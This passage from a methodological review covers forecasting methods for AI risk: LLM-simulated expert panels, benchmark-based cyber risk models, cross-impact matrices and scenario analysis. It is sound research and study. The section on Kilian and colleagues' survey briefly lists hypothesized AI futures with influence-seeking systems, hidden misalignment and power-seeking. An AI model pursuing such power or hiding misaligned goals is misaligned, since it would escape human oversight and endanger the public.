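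Nobody knows the true number of ransomware groups in a world with more capable AI, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested the LLM panels on a question with a known answer. They hid one AI system's benchmark score and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became much worse, as expected if the panels had been using that information.

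The panellists were also overconfident in the test. Depending on the benchmark, their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. SaferAI's simulations use ranges from LLM estimators as inputs, so the simulations may understate the chance of very high damage. Predicting a test score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting how criminals will behave, so success in this test is a reason to keep testing LLM estimators but weak evidence that they can predict criminal behaviour.

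### How many experts is one model?

Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement between LLM panels and human experts only as supporting evidence. A language model is trained on the same kinds of industry reports and news stories that human experts read. If those sources exaggerate the number of ransomware groups, the model and the experts are both likely to overestimate it. Murray and colleagues similarly note that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

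The problem is worse for repeated answers from the same model. The value of an extra panellist depends on how far their mistakes are independent of everyone else's. If n panellists are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)

independent panellists. With an invented correlation of 0.8, five LLM estimators are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.25. Nine human experts with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about 2.6. Human panels are therefore smaller than they look too, but adding people with different experience can lower the correlation, while running the same model again cannot.

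Researchers would have to measure the real correlations, but SaferAI's results suggest that giving one model five different profiles is not equivalent to consulting five experts. The model's answers varied less than the human experts' did, and a second round with feedback did not noticeably improve them. Unlike human panellists, the five profiles of Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same knowledge, so sharing their answers adds little new information. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, although their training data probably overlap.

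Repeated runs are more useful for testing the study than for enlarging the panel. An organiser can reword a question, remove a piece of evidence or change an assumption, and see which estimates change. Doing this before the human experts start would let the organiser fix ambiguous questions and save the experts' time for the quantities on which people and models disagree most.

Predictions that could be proved wrong would provide better evidence. Murray and colleagues propose registering forecasts before experiments that compare people's performance on cyber tasks with and without AI. They also note that one of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security firms to notice. It would still be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of AI capability, because AI systems and attack rates would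 be changing at the same time.

### Benchmarks that age quickly

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 55% of the tasks on which Anthropic tested it. The best result SaferAI had on BountyBench's hardest type of task, finding a flaw without being told what it is, was 12.5%. The public leaderboard did not yet include newer systems, so the team thought it had probably underestimated AI's abilities.

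AI companies have released much stronger systems since then. The results for "current" AI now describe the recent past, and the results for an AI system that solves every task are probably closer to the present. The human experts were least certain about their estimates for that system. Once AI systems reach the top of a benchmark, the network would give a new system the same risk estimate as its predecessor, no matter how much more dangerous it was.

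A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, doubted in 2026 that benchmark scores revealed much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation and said they were working on adding more realistic tests, incident records and other evidence.

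The same commenter questioned whether the detailed model was worth building, and suggested describing an AI system to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would cause, so that they could take into account better defences, government intervention and other effects that the model leaves out. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts answering a broad question can be imagining different scenarios without anyone noticing. They also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 that favoured breaking questions into parts, but conceded that the findings might not apply to their kind of model.

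The commenter answered part of this well by pointing out that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. SaferAI chose that structure, so a panel's agreement on the parts can make the total look more certain than it is. Asking the same experts about both the parts and the total would show how large this problem is. SaferAI's researchers would like to do that but have lacked the time and money.

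In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), Halstead and Righetti asked experts directly about malicious programs that spread by themselves. The experts estimated the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled if a particular AI capability became widely available, and their estimates of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small and the uncertainty high.

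For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

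Both studies concern a disaster of a stated size, which SaferAI's averages do not describe. They are less useful for choosing a safeguard, because a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% does not show whether AI would mainly increase the number of attackers or their chance of success. SaferAI's researchers said in the LessWrong discussion that they take a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control, where there may be no attackers to count and no past cases for a baseline.

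## The first cross-impact matrix and the rules its probabilities must obey

A Delphi panel that considers one event at a time can give forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose a panel gives a 70% chance that a treaty will stop everyone from training larger AI models throughout 2030, and a 60% chance that some company will train a larger model that year. Either forecast might be reasonable alone, but the two events cannot both happen. Because the probabilities add up to 130%, they imply at least a 30% chance that both will. Further rounds may not expose the contradiction if panellists look at the feedback on each question separately.

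In 1966, Olaf Helmer, one of the inventors of Delphi, and another forecaster, Theodore Gordon, began working on interactions between events. According to Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), they wanted to know whether people could base forecasts on how they thought future events might interact. Their first attempt was a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely. Sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would help bring about the one they wanted.

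### Gordon and Hayward's simulation

In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the game into a computer program, which they described in *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting*. They collected events from publications, interviews and their own ideas, and estimated a probability and a date for each. For every pair, they judged whether the first event would make the second more or less likely (the "mode"), how strongly, and how long the effect would take.

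The program combined these judgements in a quadratic formula, which can be rearranged as

new P = P + k × S × (t - m) / t × P × (1 - P).

P is the current probability of the affected event. The mode, k, is +1 if the first event encourages the second and -1 if it discourages it. S is the strength, from 0 to 1, t is the number of years the forecast covers, and m is the year in which the first event happens. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.20, and another event that encourages it with a strength of 0.5 happens in year 4 of 10, six-tenths of the period remains for the effect. The new probability is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.248.

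Gordon and Hayward chose the formula because it was convenient and intuitively appealing, and they did not insist on it. It keeps every probability between 0 and 1 and gives late events less effect than early ones.

One run of the program has four steps:

1. The computer picks an undecided event at random, except that events which must precede others come first.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its current probability.
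3. If the event happens, the program updates the probabilities of the remaining events. If it doesn't, they stay the same.
4. The computer repeats these steps until it has decided every event.

An invented run has three events: a developer publishes an advanced AI model (40%), criminals use such a model in a major cyberattack (20%), and governments ban publication (10%). The computer picks publication first and draws 0.31, so the model is published. With the strength and timing above, this raises the chance of an attack to 24.8%. The computer then draws 0.62 for the ban, which doesn't happen, and 0.22 for the attack, which does, though it wouldn't have at the original 20%.

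Gordon and Hayward did 1,000 runs and took the share of runs in which an event happened as its final probability. They could then see which events' probabilities rose or fell most because of the interactions. They could also test a policy by raising an event's initial probability, as if somebody had spent money to make it more likely, and running the program again.

Their retrospective test was about the decision to deploy Minuteman, an American nuclear missile that entered service in 1962. They knew the outcome and made all the estimates themselves, so hindsight could have influenced both the probabilities and the impacts. A good result would show that the program could reproduce known history, but would be weak evidence that it could predict anything. In their other application, they examined how new technology and changing attitudes might affect future transport. Fast underground trains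 gained more than any other mode, but that result also depended on the two men's own estimates.

### Probabilities that can be true together

Gordon and Hayward's program did not check whether the estimates for a pair of events were compatible. Later versions used estimated conditional probabilities, which analysts can check for coherence.

Let A be a leading AI company cutting its safety tests within five years, and B a serious accident with one of its models in the same period. An expert puts P(A) at 0.3 and P(B) at 0.2. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the company would then cut its tests in 30 and have an accident in 20. Even if every accident happens in a future with reduced testing, only 20 of those 30 futures can contain one, so P(B|A) can't exceed 20/30, or about 0.67. An estimate of 0.8 would require both events to happen in 24 futures, but only 20 have an accident.

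For any two events, the limits are

(P(A) + P(B) - 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ P(B) / P(A),

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative and 1 as the upper limit if the right side is above 1. The lower limit matters when both events are fairly likely. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and the other 60%, so they must coincide at least 10% of the time. The probability of the first given the second then has to be between 0.17 and 0.83.

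The expert can't tell from the formula which answer to change. The 0.8 may have been too high, or the expert may have forgotten about reduced testing when estimating the overall chance of an accident. Gordon thinks one of the main benefits of the method is what people learn by resolving such conflicts.

Suppose the expert lowers P(B|A) to 0.5. Both events then happen in 15 futures, which leaves five accidents among the 70 futures without reduced testing. P(B|not A) is 5/70, or about 0.07, and P(A|B) is 15/20, or 0.75. The expert's other estimates determine both numbers, so asking for them separately adds no information if the answers are coherent, though it can still be a useful check.

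Answers can each fall within their limits and still contradict each other. In Gordon's worked example about the chemical industry, there is a 15% chance that the use of plastics will grow sixfold and a 20% chance of more government intervention in innovation. If the use of plastics grows that much, the chance of more intervention rises to 30%. If intervention increases, the chance of that growth in plastics falls to 10%. Both answers are within the limits, but the first implies that the two events occur together in 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of futures, and the second implies 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. No coherent set of probabilities allows one event to make another more likely while the second makes the first less likely.

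Yet the numbers fit a plausible balancing loop, in which more plastic waste leads to stricter rules and stricter rules hold back plastics. The contradiction arises because a conditional probability does not specify which event happens first. Mitchell and Tydeman, two critics of the early methods, reported that people often read "if A occurs" as "if A occurs first". On that reading, both of Gordon's answers could be right, but they would not be ordinary conditional probabilities, so the coherence formula would be the wrong test for them.

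### Problems with the simulation rules

In the 1970s, critics and later developers found several faults in the original program. Selwyn Enzer objected that the quadratic formula limited how far one event could move the probability of another. An event with a 20% chance can rise to 36% at most, and one with a 1% chance to less than 2%. This limit is a serious fault when analysing catastrophes. If experts believed that the theft of an AI model would raise the chance of a particular attack from 1% to 20%, the program could not represent their belief.

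Enzer solved this by multiplying odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25% corresponds to odds of 1/3 and 60% to odds of 1.5. If A raises B from 25% to 60%, it multiplies B's odds by 4.5. The program uses the same multiplier even when another event has already changed B's probability. If that event reduced B to 10%, for example, A raises it to 33%. This removes the old ceiling, but it assumes that A has the same effect on B's odds whatever else has happened.

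Another fault was that the original program left probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen. In the testing example, suppose the program always determines A's outcome before B's. The company cuts its tests in 30% of runs, and the chance of an accident rises to 50%. In the other 70% it should fall to 7%, but the program would leave it at 20%. Accidents would then happen in 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29% of runs. The simulation would have raised the risk by almost half only because it counted the effect of reduced testing twice.

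However, 29% would be correct if the expert had meant 20% to be the chance of an accident without reduced testing. According to Gordon, some studies ask experts to consider each event in isolation, while others ask for estimates that already allow for the other events. An organiser who doesn't tell the panel which kind of estimate to give can't interpret a difference between the initial and final probabilities.

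The random order of events also affects the results, as Gordon's chemical industry example shows. If computers take over much of chemical research, the chance of declining returns from conventional research should fall from 20% to 5%. But when he sets the probability of the first event to 100% and runs the program, the probability of the second falls only to 13%. This is probably because the second event is decided before the first in about half of the runs, too early for the first to affect it, which would give an average of 12.5%. All eight results in Gordon's two tests of this kind are within about a percentage point of the midpoint between the original probability and the intended one.

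A policymaker who read the 13% as the effect of computerised research would therefore see only about half the effect the experts described. Deciding the policy event first in every run would solve this. More generally, events should be decided in the order they are likely to occur, unless that order is unknown.

Murray Turoff instead assumed that people's estimates were consistent, showed them on a computer what their answers implied, and let them revise the answers until the results matched their expectations. This can reveal that someone misunderstood a question. It can also let people adjust the model until it confirms what they already believed, in which case its agreement is no evidence that they are right.

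### What pairs leave open

A matrix of ten events contains 90 conditional probabilities. If the answers are coherent, only 45 of these are free, because P(A|B) follows from P(B|A) and the two marginals. A full joint distribution gives a probability to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of events occurring or not occurring, and 1,023 of these probabilities are free because they must all add up to 1. With the ten marginal probabilities, the matrix supplies at most 55 pieces of information about these 1,023 numbers.

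The missing information concerns what happens when three or more events coincide. Suppose an AI company relies on three safeguards. Each has a 10% chance of failing, and if any one fails, each of the others has a 20% chance of failing. Every pair therefore fails together in 2% of futures. The following two sets of 1,000 futures both fit this matrix exactly:

| Safeguards that fail | First set | Second set |
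|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 740 |
| Exactly one | 180 | 240 |
| Exactly two | 60 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 20 |

If a catastrophe requires all three safeguards to fail, the risk could be anything from zero to 2%. The odds method gives about 0.7%, but it assumes that the multipliers stay the same, because nobody has estimated how likely the third safeguard is to fail after the other two have. An intruder who has defeated two safeguards may have the staff passwords needed to defeat the third, or the second failure may alert somebody who shuts down the system.

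Norman Dalkey pointed out in the 1970s that to work out how likely whole scenarios are, analysts need either estimates of these higher-order interactions or a better-founded assumption about them. Gordon also acknowledges that the important interactions may involve three or more events, but says that including them would make collecting the judgements enormously more complex.

Even judging events in pairs takes a lot of work. Gordon writes that most studies include between 10 and 40 events, and 40 events require 1,560 conditional judgements. He warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". In a bachelor's thesis on collecting such judgements from experts, *Asiantuntija-arvioiden määrittäminen todennäköisyyspohjaiseen ristivaikutusarviointiin*, Lyly (2020) expects larger studies to take much more time and effort and to be difficult to run remotely. An organiser could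 reduce the work by asking only about pairs that seem connected, but leaving a cell blank and then treating the events as independent is also a judgement, which someone should have to justify.

### Bounds on risk from incomplete answers

If the experts' answers do not determine a single risk, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest risks that fit them. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this. The method is intended for safety-critical systems, where failing to act on a real danger can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution, so a risk estimate may be too high but should not be too low.

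The analyst begins with all the scenarios, each a combination of one outcome for every uncertain factor. Each expert judgement constrains the scenarios' probabilities. For example, if experts give the first safeguard a 10% chance of failing, the probabilities of all the scenarios in which it fails must add up to 0.1. Experts can give ranges instead of exact figures. A computer then searches for the sets of probabilities that give the highest and lowest risk while satisfying every constraint.

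For the three safeguards, the answer is 0% to 2%. If the company had said in advance that it would tolerate a 3% risk, it would need no more estimates. If its limit were 1%, it could ask the experts how likely the third safeguard is to fail once the other two have failed. An answer of 20% to 40% would narrow the range to between 0.4% and 0.8%. This takes fewer questions than collecting 1,023 probabilities, because the company asks about three events together only where its decision depends on the answer.

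Salo and colleagues measure the connection between two events by the ratio

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

In the testing example, the ratio is 0.15 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 2.5. An accident is 2.5 times as likely if testing is reduced, and reduced testing is 2.5 times as likely if there has been an accident. Because the same ratio applies in both directions, the expert answers one question instead of two. Coherence also limits the ratio, which can't exceed 3.3 here. This is equivalent to the limit of 0.67.

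Before asking each new question, the software can calculate such limits from all the earlier answers and show the expert which values are still possible. Salo and colleagues strongly recommend checking for contradictions as the judgements are collected. If an organiser discovers a contradiction only after collecting 100 judgements, it can be very hard to tell which of them is wrong. But when answers are checked this way, an early mistake will restrict all the later ones, so experts should also be free to go back and change their earlier answers.

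Their application is a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. It has nine factors, including earthquakes, the flow of water, cracks and the speed at which the barriers degrade. Seven factors have two possible outcomes and two have three, giving 2⁷ × 3² = 1,152 scenarios. For each scenario, earlier studies supplied the chance that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold. The researchers then calculated the highest possible overall chance of exceeding it, adding information in three steps:

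| Information included | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the marginal probabilities | 57.6% |
| Plus the strength of the direct links between factors | 57.1% |
| Plus near-independence among six factors | 42.7% |

Salo and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrative and don't indicate how safe the repository is. Information about which factors influence each other hardly reduced the bound, while information that six of them are almost unrelated reduced it a great deal. Without the latter, the bound had to cover cases in which all the bad outcomes tend to occur together.

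This may be a problem for AI. Whether a repository has cracks before an earthquake probably has little to do with whether the earthquake happens. But poor testing, weak security and rushed releases could all result from the same competition between companies, so few experts would call them almost independent. The upper bound might then stay too high to help with a decision. A wide range would still be an honest summary of what the experts know, and better than a precise figure that depends on an unstated assumption.

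The application also avoided two of the most difficult tasks. It took its probability judgements from an existing Bayesian network rather than a new panel, and the probability of harm in each scenario from earlier work. The study therefore shows that the calculation works, but not that experts can supply good ratios. There is no accepted model of AI catastrophes that could estimate the harm in 1,152 scenarios. Salo and colleagues suggest letting harm depend on only two or three factors, or using a cautious upper estimate for every scenario. The first approach could miss a dangerous combination of four factors, and the second could make the overall bound even higher.

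### How likely scenarios can hide a catastrophe

Many planning exercises describe only four to eight scenarios, although their factors allow thousands. This may be enough to start a discussion, but it can seriously understate a risk. The total probability of a catastrophe is the sum, over all scenarios, of

P(scenario) × P(catastrophe | scenario).

Salo and colleagues point out that leaving scenarios out of the sum makes the risk estimate too low unless the analyst raises the other terms to compensate. Suppose the eight most likely scenarios cover 90% of the total probability, and each has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Together they add 0.9 percentage points to the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% in the remaining scenarios, those add another 3 points, so an analyst who left them out would miss more than three quarters of the risk.

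Some rules for choosing scenarios almost inevitably leave out unlikely catastrophes. According to Gordon, Turoff built a scenario by assuming that every event with a probability of at least 0.5 happened and no other event did. Under this rule, a catastrophe with a 10% chance would never appear, and neither would any cause with a probability below 0.5.

With random sampling, the number of runs needed depends on what the analyst is estimating. In the 1970s, Johnson found that the average probabilities of single events stabilised after about 50 runs. But a combination of events with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, the number Gordon and Hayward used. To estimate its probability with a typical error of about 10%, an analyst would need roughly 100,000 runs.

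A modern computer can do that many runs quickly, and with ten yes-or-no events a program can calculate the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations directly. Errors in the matrix itself are harder to deal with, because more runs only reproduce its assumptions more precisely.

In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, which has not been peer-reviewed, Ross (2026) proposes sampling a different matrix for each run when the influences between factors are uncertain. Outcomes that are rare under a central matrix may then appear more often. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Now suppose the experts are unsure whether society is robust, with a 1% chance at every step, or fragile, with a 19% chance. If they consider both equally likely, the average chance at each step is still 10%,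 but the average probability of all three steps is 0.34%, more than three times the figure from the central matrix.

Ross uses a version of cross-impact analysis with scores instead of probabilities, and says this version doesn't provide scenario probabilities or conservative bounds on risk. It can help analysts find surprising outcomes, but they would need another method to estimate how likely those outcomes are. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, later proposed a version for exploring scenarios that keeps the probabilities.

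None of these methods can include a factor that nobody has thought of. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, found no consensus in that field on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive, and argued that analysts should explain why they consider only some factors. The upper bound for Dessel is conservative about how the nine factors combine, but it doesn't account for a tenth factor that could make things worse. A list of AI risks is likely to be less complete, because people have studied them for less time and the technology is still changing.

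### Correlations or causes

Koessler and Schuett describe cross-impact analysis as a way of establishing correlations, which fits Salo and colleagues' version. Their ratio is the same in both directions, and they say explicitly that it need not reflect a causal relationship. In the Dessel study, a major earthquake makes rapid degradation of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely, so rapid degradation makes it more likely, by the same factor, that there has been a major earthquake. This second statement is true because damaged barriers are evidence of an earthquake, even though repairing them would not prevent one.

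The description does not fit Gordon and Hayward's version, because they asked causal questions: whether one event would encourage or discourage another, how strongly and after how long. Their policy tests also make sense only if the links are causal, since spending money to bring about an event is pointless if the event is merely a sign of the desired outcome. Like the arrows that a group draws on a causal map, the answers were opinions and could not establish that a causal link existed.

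Enzer and Alter concluded that conditional probabilities did not apply directly to causal situations, and that early ways of collecting data had blurred the distinction between correlation and causality. Gordon blurs it in his plastics example when he explains one of the answers causally, checks it against a limit for ordinary conditional probabilities, and then uses the matrix to test the effects of events.

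An organiser can avoid the confusion by deciding what the matrix is for. To estimate the chance that several AI risks occur together, experts should say how likely B is among the futures in which A occurs, whatever the reason for the connection. To choose a policy, they should say how B's chances would change if somebody caused or prevented A. The coherence limits apply to the first set of answers. The second set needs a causal model and a separate judgement in each direction, because A's effect on B does not determine B's effect on A. For ten events, asking both questions about every pair would require 45 conditional probabilities and 90 causal judgements, in addition to the ten marginal probabilities.

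## Cross-impact analysis without probabilities and scenarios of AI futures

Cross-impact balances, a form of cross-impact analysis that dates from 2001, requires judgements about how developments influence each other, but not estimates of their probabilities. For example, a panel may agree that a run of serious accidents would help to bring about strict AI regulation, even if it cannot say whether such regulation has a 20% or a 40% chance. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) presents the method partly as an answer to critics who objected to basing complex calculations on expert opinion. The method's arithmetic consists of adding small whole numbers and comparing the totals.

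The analyst lists the factors that matter and gives each one two or more possible states. Experts then score, usually from -3 to +3, how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors. A scenario consists of one chosen state for each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each state, chosen or not, receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The scenario is self-consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the chosen one.

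### Three factors and eight scenarios

Take three factors with invented scores. The race between AI developers is intense or moderate, rules are strict or loose, and serious incidents are frequent or rare. Each row shows the effect of one state:

| | Effect on strict rules | Effect on an intense race | Effect on frequent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | -1 | | +2 |
| Moderate race | +1 | | -1 |
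| Strict rules | | -2 | -1 |
| Loose rules | | +2 | +1 |
| Frequent incidents | +2 | 0 | |
| Rare incidents | -1 | 0 | |

The other state of each factor takes the opposite score, so an intense race gives loose rules +1. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores one state gives to a factor's alternatives add up to zero, because a push towards one alternative is a push away from the others. Only the differences between these scores affect the result.

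A scenario with an intense race, loose rules and frequent incidents fails the test. Loose rules give an intense race +2 and a moderate one -2, so the race is in its favoured state. Frequent incidents get 2 + 1 = +3, so incidents are also in their favoured state. But the rules are not, because strict rules get -1 from the race and +2 from the incidents, a total of +1, while loose rules total -1. The incidents create more pressure for regulation than the race creates against it.

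In symbols, a scenario z passes if, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

where zᵢ is the chosen state of factor i, Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score it gives to state l of factor j, and the sums cover all the factors i. With three factors an analyst can check every combination by hand:

| Race | Rules | Incidents | Factors in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Strict | Frequent | Race |
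| Intense | Strict | Rare | All three |
| Intense | Loose | Frequent | Rules |
| Intense | Loose | Rare | Incidents |
| Moderate | Strict | Frequent | Incidents |
| Moderate | Strict | Rare | None |
| Moderate | Loose | Frequent | Race and rules |
| Moderate | Loose | Rare | Race |

The only self-consistent scenario is a moderate race with strict rules and rare incidents. The moderate race gives strict rules +1 and the rare incidents give them -1, so strict and loose rules tie at 0. Weimer-Jehle's test accepts ties but labels such scenarios "marginal". A reader who saw only the list of consistent scenarios would not know that the influences in this one favour strict rules no more than loose ones.

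The result also depends heavily on one score. If frequent incidents no longer lead to stricter rules, perhaps because the public gets used to them or companies keep them secret, that +2 becomes 0. With an intense race and frequent incidents, strict rules then get -1 and loose rules +1. The intense race, loose rules and frequent incidents now support one another, so this scenario is self-consistent, as the safe one already was. Two experts who disagree about whether incidents lead to stricter rules therefore also disagree about whether a dangerous state can last.

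In larger examples, the test can eliminate nearly all combinations. Weimer-Jehle describes five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, and whose opinions influence one another. Of the 243 possible combinations of opinions, two are self-consistent. In both, two people who do not directly influence each other hold the same opinion. The method can therefore reveal indirect effects that nobody scored.

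Like the probabilities in Gordon's method, the scores describe factors two at a time. Adding them up assumes that incidents promote regulation equally strongly whether the race is intense or moderate. If experts think governments would ignore incidents during an intense race, someone has to write a special rule for that combination.

### A survey of AI futures by another method

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses general morphological analysis to study AI futures, although Koessler and Schuett describe it as cross-impact analysis. The analyst divides a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions in each, and removes self-contradictory combinations. This is a weaker test than Weimer-Jehle's. For example, it would keep a combination of an intense race and strict rules because the two can exist at the same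 time, even if each would tend to undo the other.

The study has 14 dimensions, such as how quickly AI improves, who develops it first, how strongly countries compete and how well safety techniques work. It lists 46 conditions across these dimensions, though the paper gives the total as 47. The conditions can combine in about 15 million ways. Kilian and colleagues asked how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security, but they set no threshold for catastrophe.

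They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They had sought respondents at universities, AI companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, defence and intelligence organisations, AI alignment forums, and conferences on existential risk. The last two sources probably brought in many people already worried about AI. Participants who rated their own knowledge as basic gave much more scattered answers. Some respondents found impact especially hard to judge, which may explain why fewer people completed that survey.

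On a scale of 0 to 100, respondents gave the highest average impact ratings to a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days (88), an AI arms race (86) and AI systems that seek influence (84). They thought the arms race and influence-seeking fairly likely, at 67 and 65, but rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 45. The condition they rated most likely, at 78, was that advanced AI would first appear in the United States or western Europe.

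Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions and averaged their ratings. They used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar numbers, and wrote a story for each group:

| Scenario | Main features | Arrival of advanced AI | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow progress, isolated countries, widely available AI | After about 2062 | Misuse, above all complex cyberattacks |
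| Accelerating Change | Powerful companies, competition between blocs, moderate capability | About 2042 to 2062 | Change too fast for institutions, and power moving from states to companies |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI agents adapting to one another across networks | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals and runaway networks |
| Emergence | Arms race, secret projects, fast takeoff outside the West | Before 2042 | System failures, hidden misalignment and power-seeking |

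They judged Emergence the least likely and most damaging of the four. The table is useful for planning because the risks call for different precautions. Better network security would help in Balancing Act, for example, but would do little about the concentration of corporate power in Accelerating Change.

However, the survey did not ask about interactions. Respondents were instructed to judge each condition independently, and Kilian and colleagues derived the connections from the ratings afterwards. One of their examples pairs human-level AI, with a likelihood of 51, with a competitive takeoff, at 55, for an average of 53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 51%, and it could be far lower. The ratings for when advanced AI might arrive don't behave like probabilities either. The three periods received 42, 66 and 43, a total of 151, although they overlap by only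 a few years. Kilian and colleagues presented the exercise to participants as ranking rather than prediction, which makes the ratings easier to defend but the scenario likelihoods harder to interpret.

A related weakness is that the clustering groups conditions because respondents rated them as similarly likely and similarly serious, which is no evidence that one would help cause the other. Accelerating Change, for instance, combines competition between blocs with fairly strong governance and safety standards, and Kilian and colleagues concede that some of its conditions are "less intuitive". A cross-impact matrix would have required experts to score whether that competition strengthens or weakens the standards.

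The study also reports correlations between ratings as a measure of how far the dimensions depend on each other, including -0.76 between risk and governance. But these correlations show which ratings vary together, and someone who gives high ratings to both an arms race and a fast takeoff may think that neither would cause the other.

The study's view of AI is dated. Kilian and colleagues wrote when the models that had surpassed expectations were Google's PaLM, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato. The Balancing Act scenario assumes that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022. Respondents rated the likelihood of this at only 27, and AI is now far more capable. The other scenarios have not been so clearly contradicted, but their dates and ratings reflect what a particular group expected in 2022.

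The shortcut did save a lot of work. Each of the 46 conditions needed two ratings, one for likelihood and one for impact, which made 92 in total. A full cross-impact matrix would have needed 1,962 scores, one for each condition's effect on each condition in the other dimensions.

### A matrix filled in by simulated experts

A large language model can produce that many scores quickly. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used one to build a matrix for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The matrix has 15 factors, including public acceptance, grid development and the strictness of climate policy. Each factor has three states, which gives more than 14 million scenarios and requires 1,890 scores.

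One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated all five experts, who specialised in policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. It worked through the factors, their states and their effects in small batches. For each item, every simulated expert had to take a position and argue with the others before the panel gave one agreed answer. The instructions asked for criticism and warned against agreeing too quickly. The panel also rated its confidence in every score from 1 to 5.

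The simulation uses these confidence levels to draw a different matrix in each of 10,000 runs, with scores varying more where the panel was less confident. At the lowest confidence level, the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a scale that runs only from -3 to +3. The uncertainty also grows for later years. Each run produces a pathway, which is a series of scenarios at five-year intervals. The model then simulated ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, who chose one pathway, and three more experts, who turned it into figures for energy models.

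The panel could also include an interaction between three factors. When public acceptance is high, fast permitting gets an extra point for its effect on the electricity grid. An analyst of AI risk could use a similar rule to give incidents a weaker effect on regulation during an intense race.

Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. They kept the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that readers can trace each decision, and they recommend that human experts step in where needed. A reader could use the transcripts to spot a bad argument for a score, but not to learn whether energy specialists would have given the same score. It would be fairly easy to ask specialists to fill in a random sample of cells without seeing the model's answers.

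Like the invented profiles in SaferAI's cyber study, five roles played by one model are not independent experts. Because the roles must agree on every score, their disagreement appears in the matrix only where it lowers the confidence level.

The finished matrix may be too optimistic. In a later analysis, Ross found that it has one dominant resting point, with emissions heading for net zero, a strong grid and high investment. Yet the simulated panel judged that Germany's 2030 targets were at risk and that its 2045 target was not secure. The stakeholder panel was then told to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. Anyone using the method for AI risk would need to check whether the matrix made a safe outcome almost inevitable and, if so, whether the scores that produced this result were well founded.

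Ross and Ross say that the process takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing to repeat. This makes it useful for testing how far the results depend on the choice of factors or the wording of questions. They also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story, because the test covers only the scores.

### Consistent is not the same as likely

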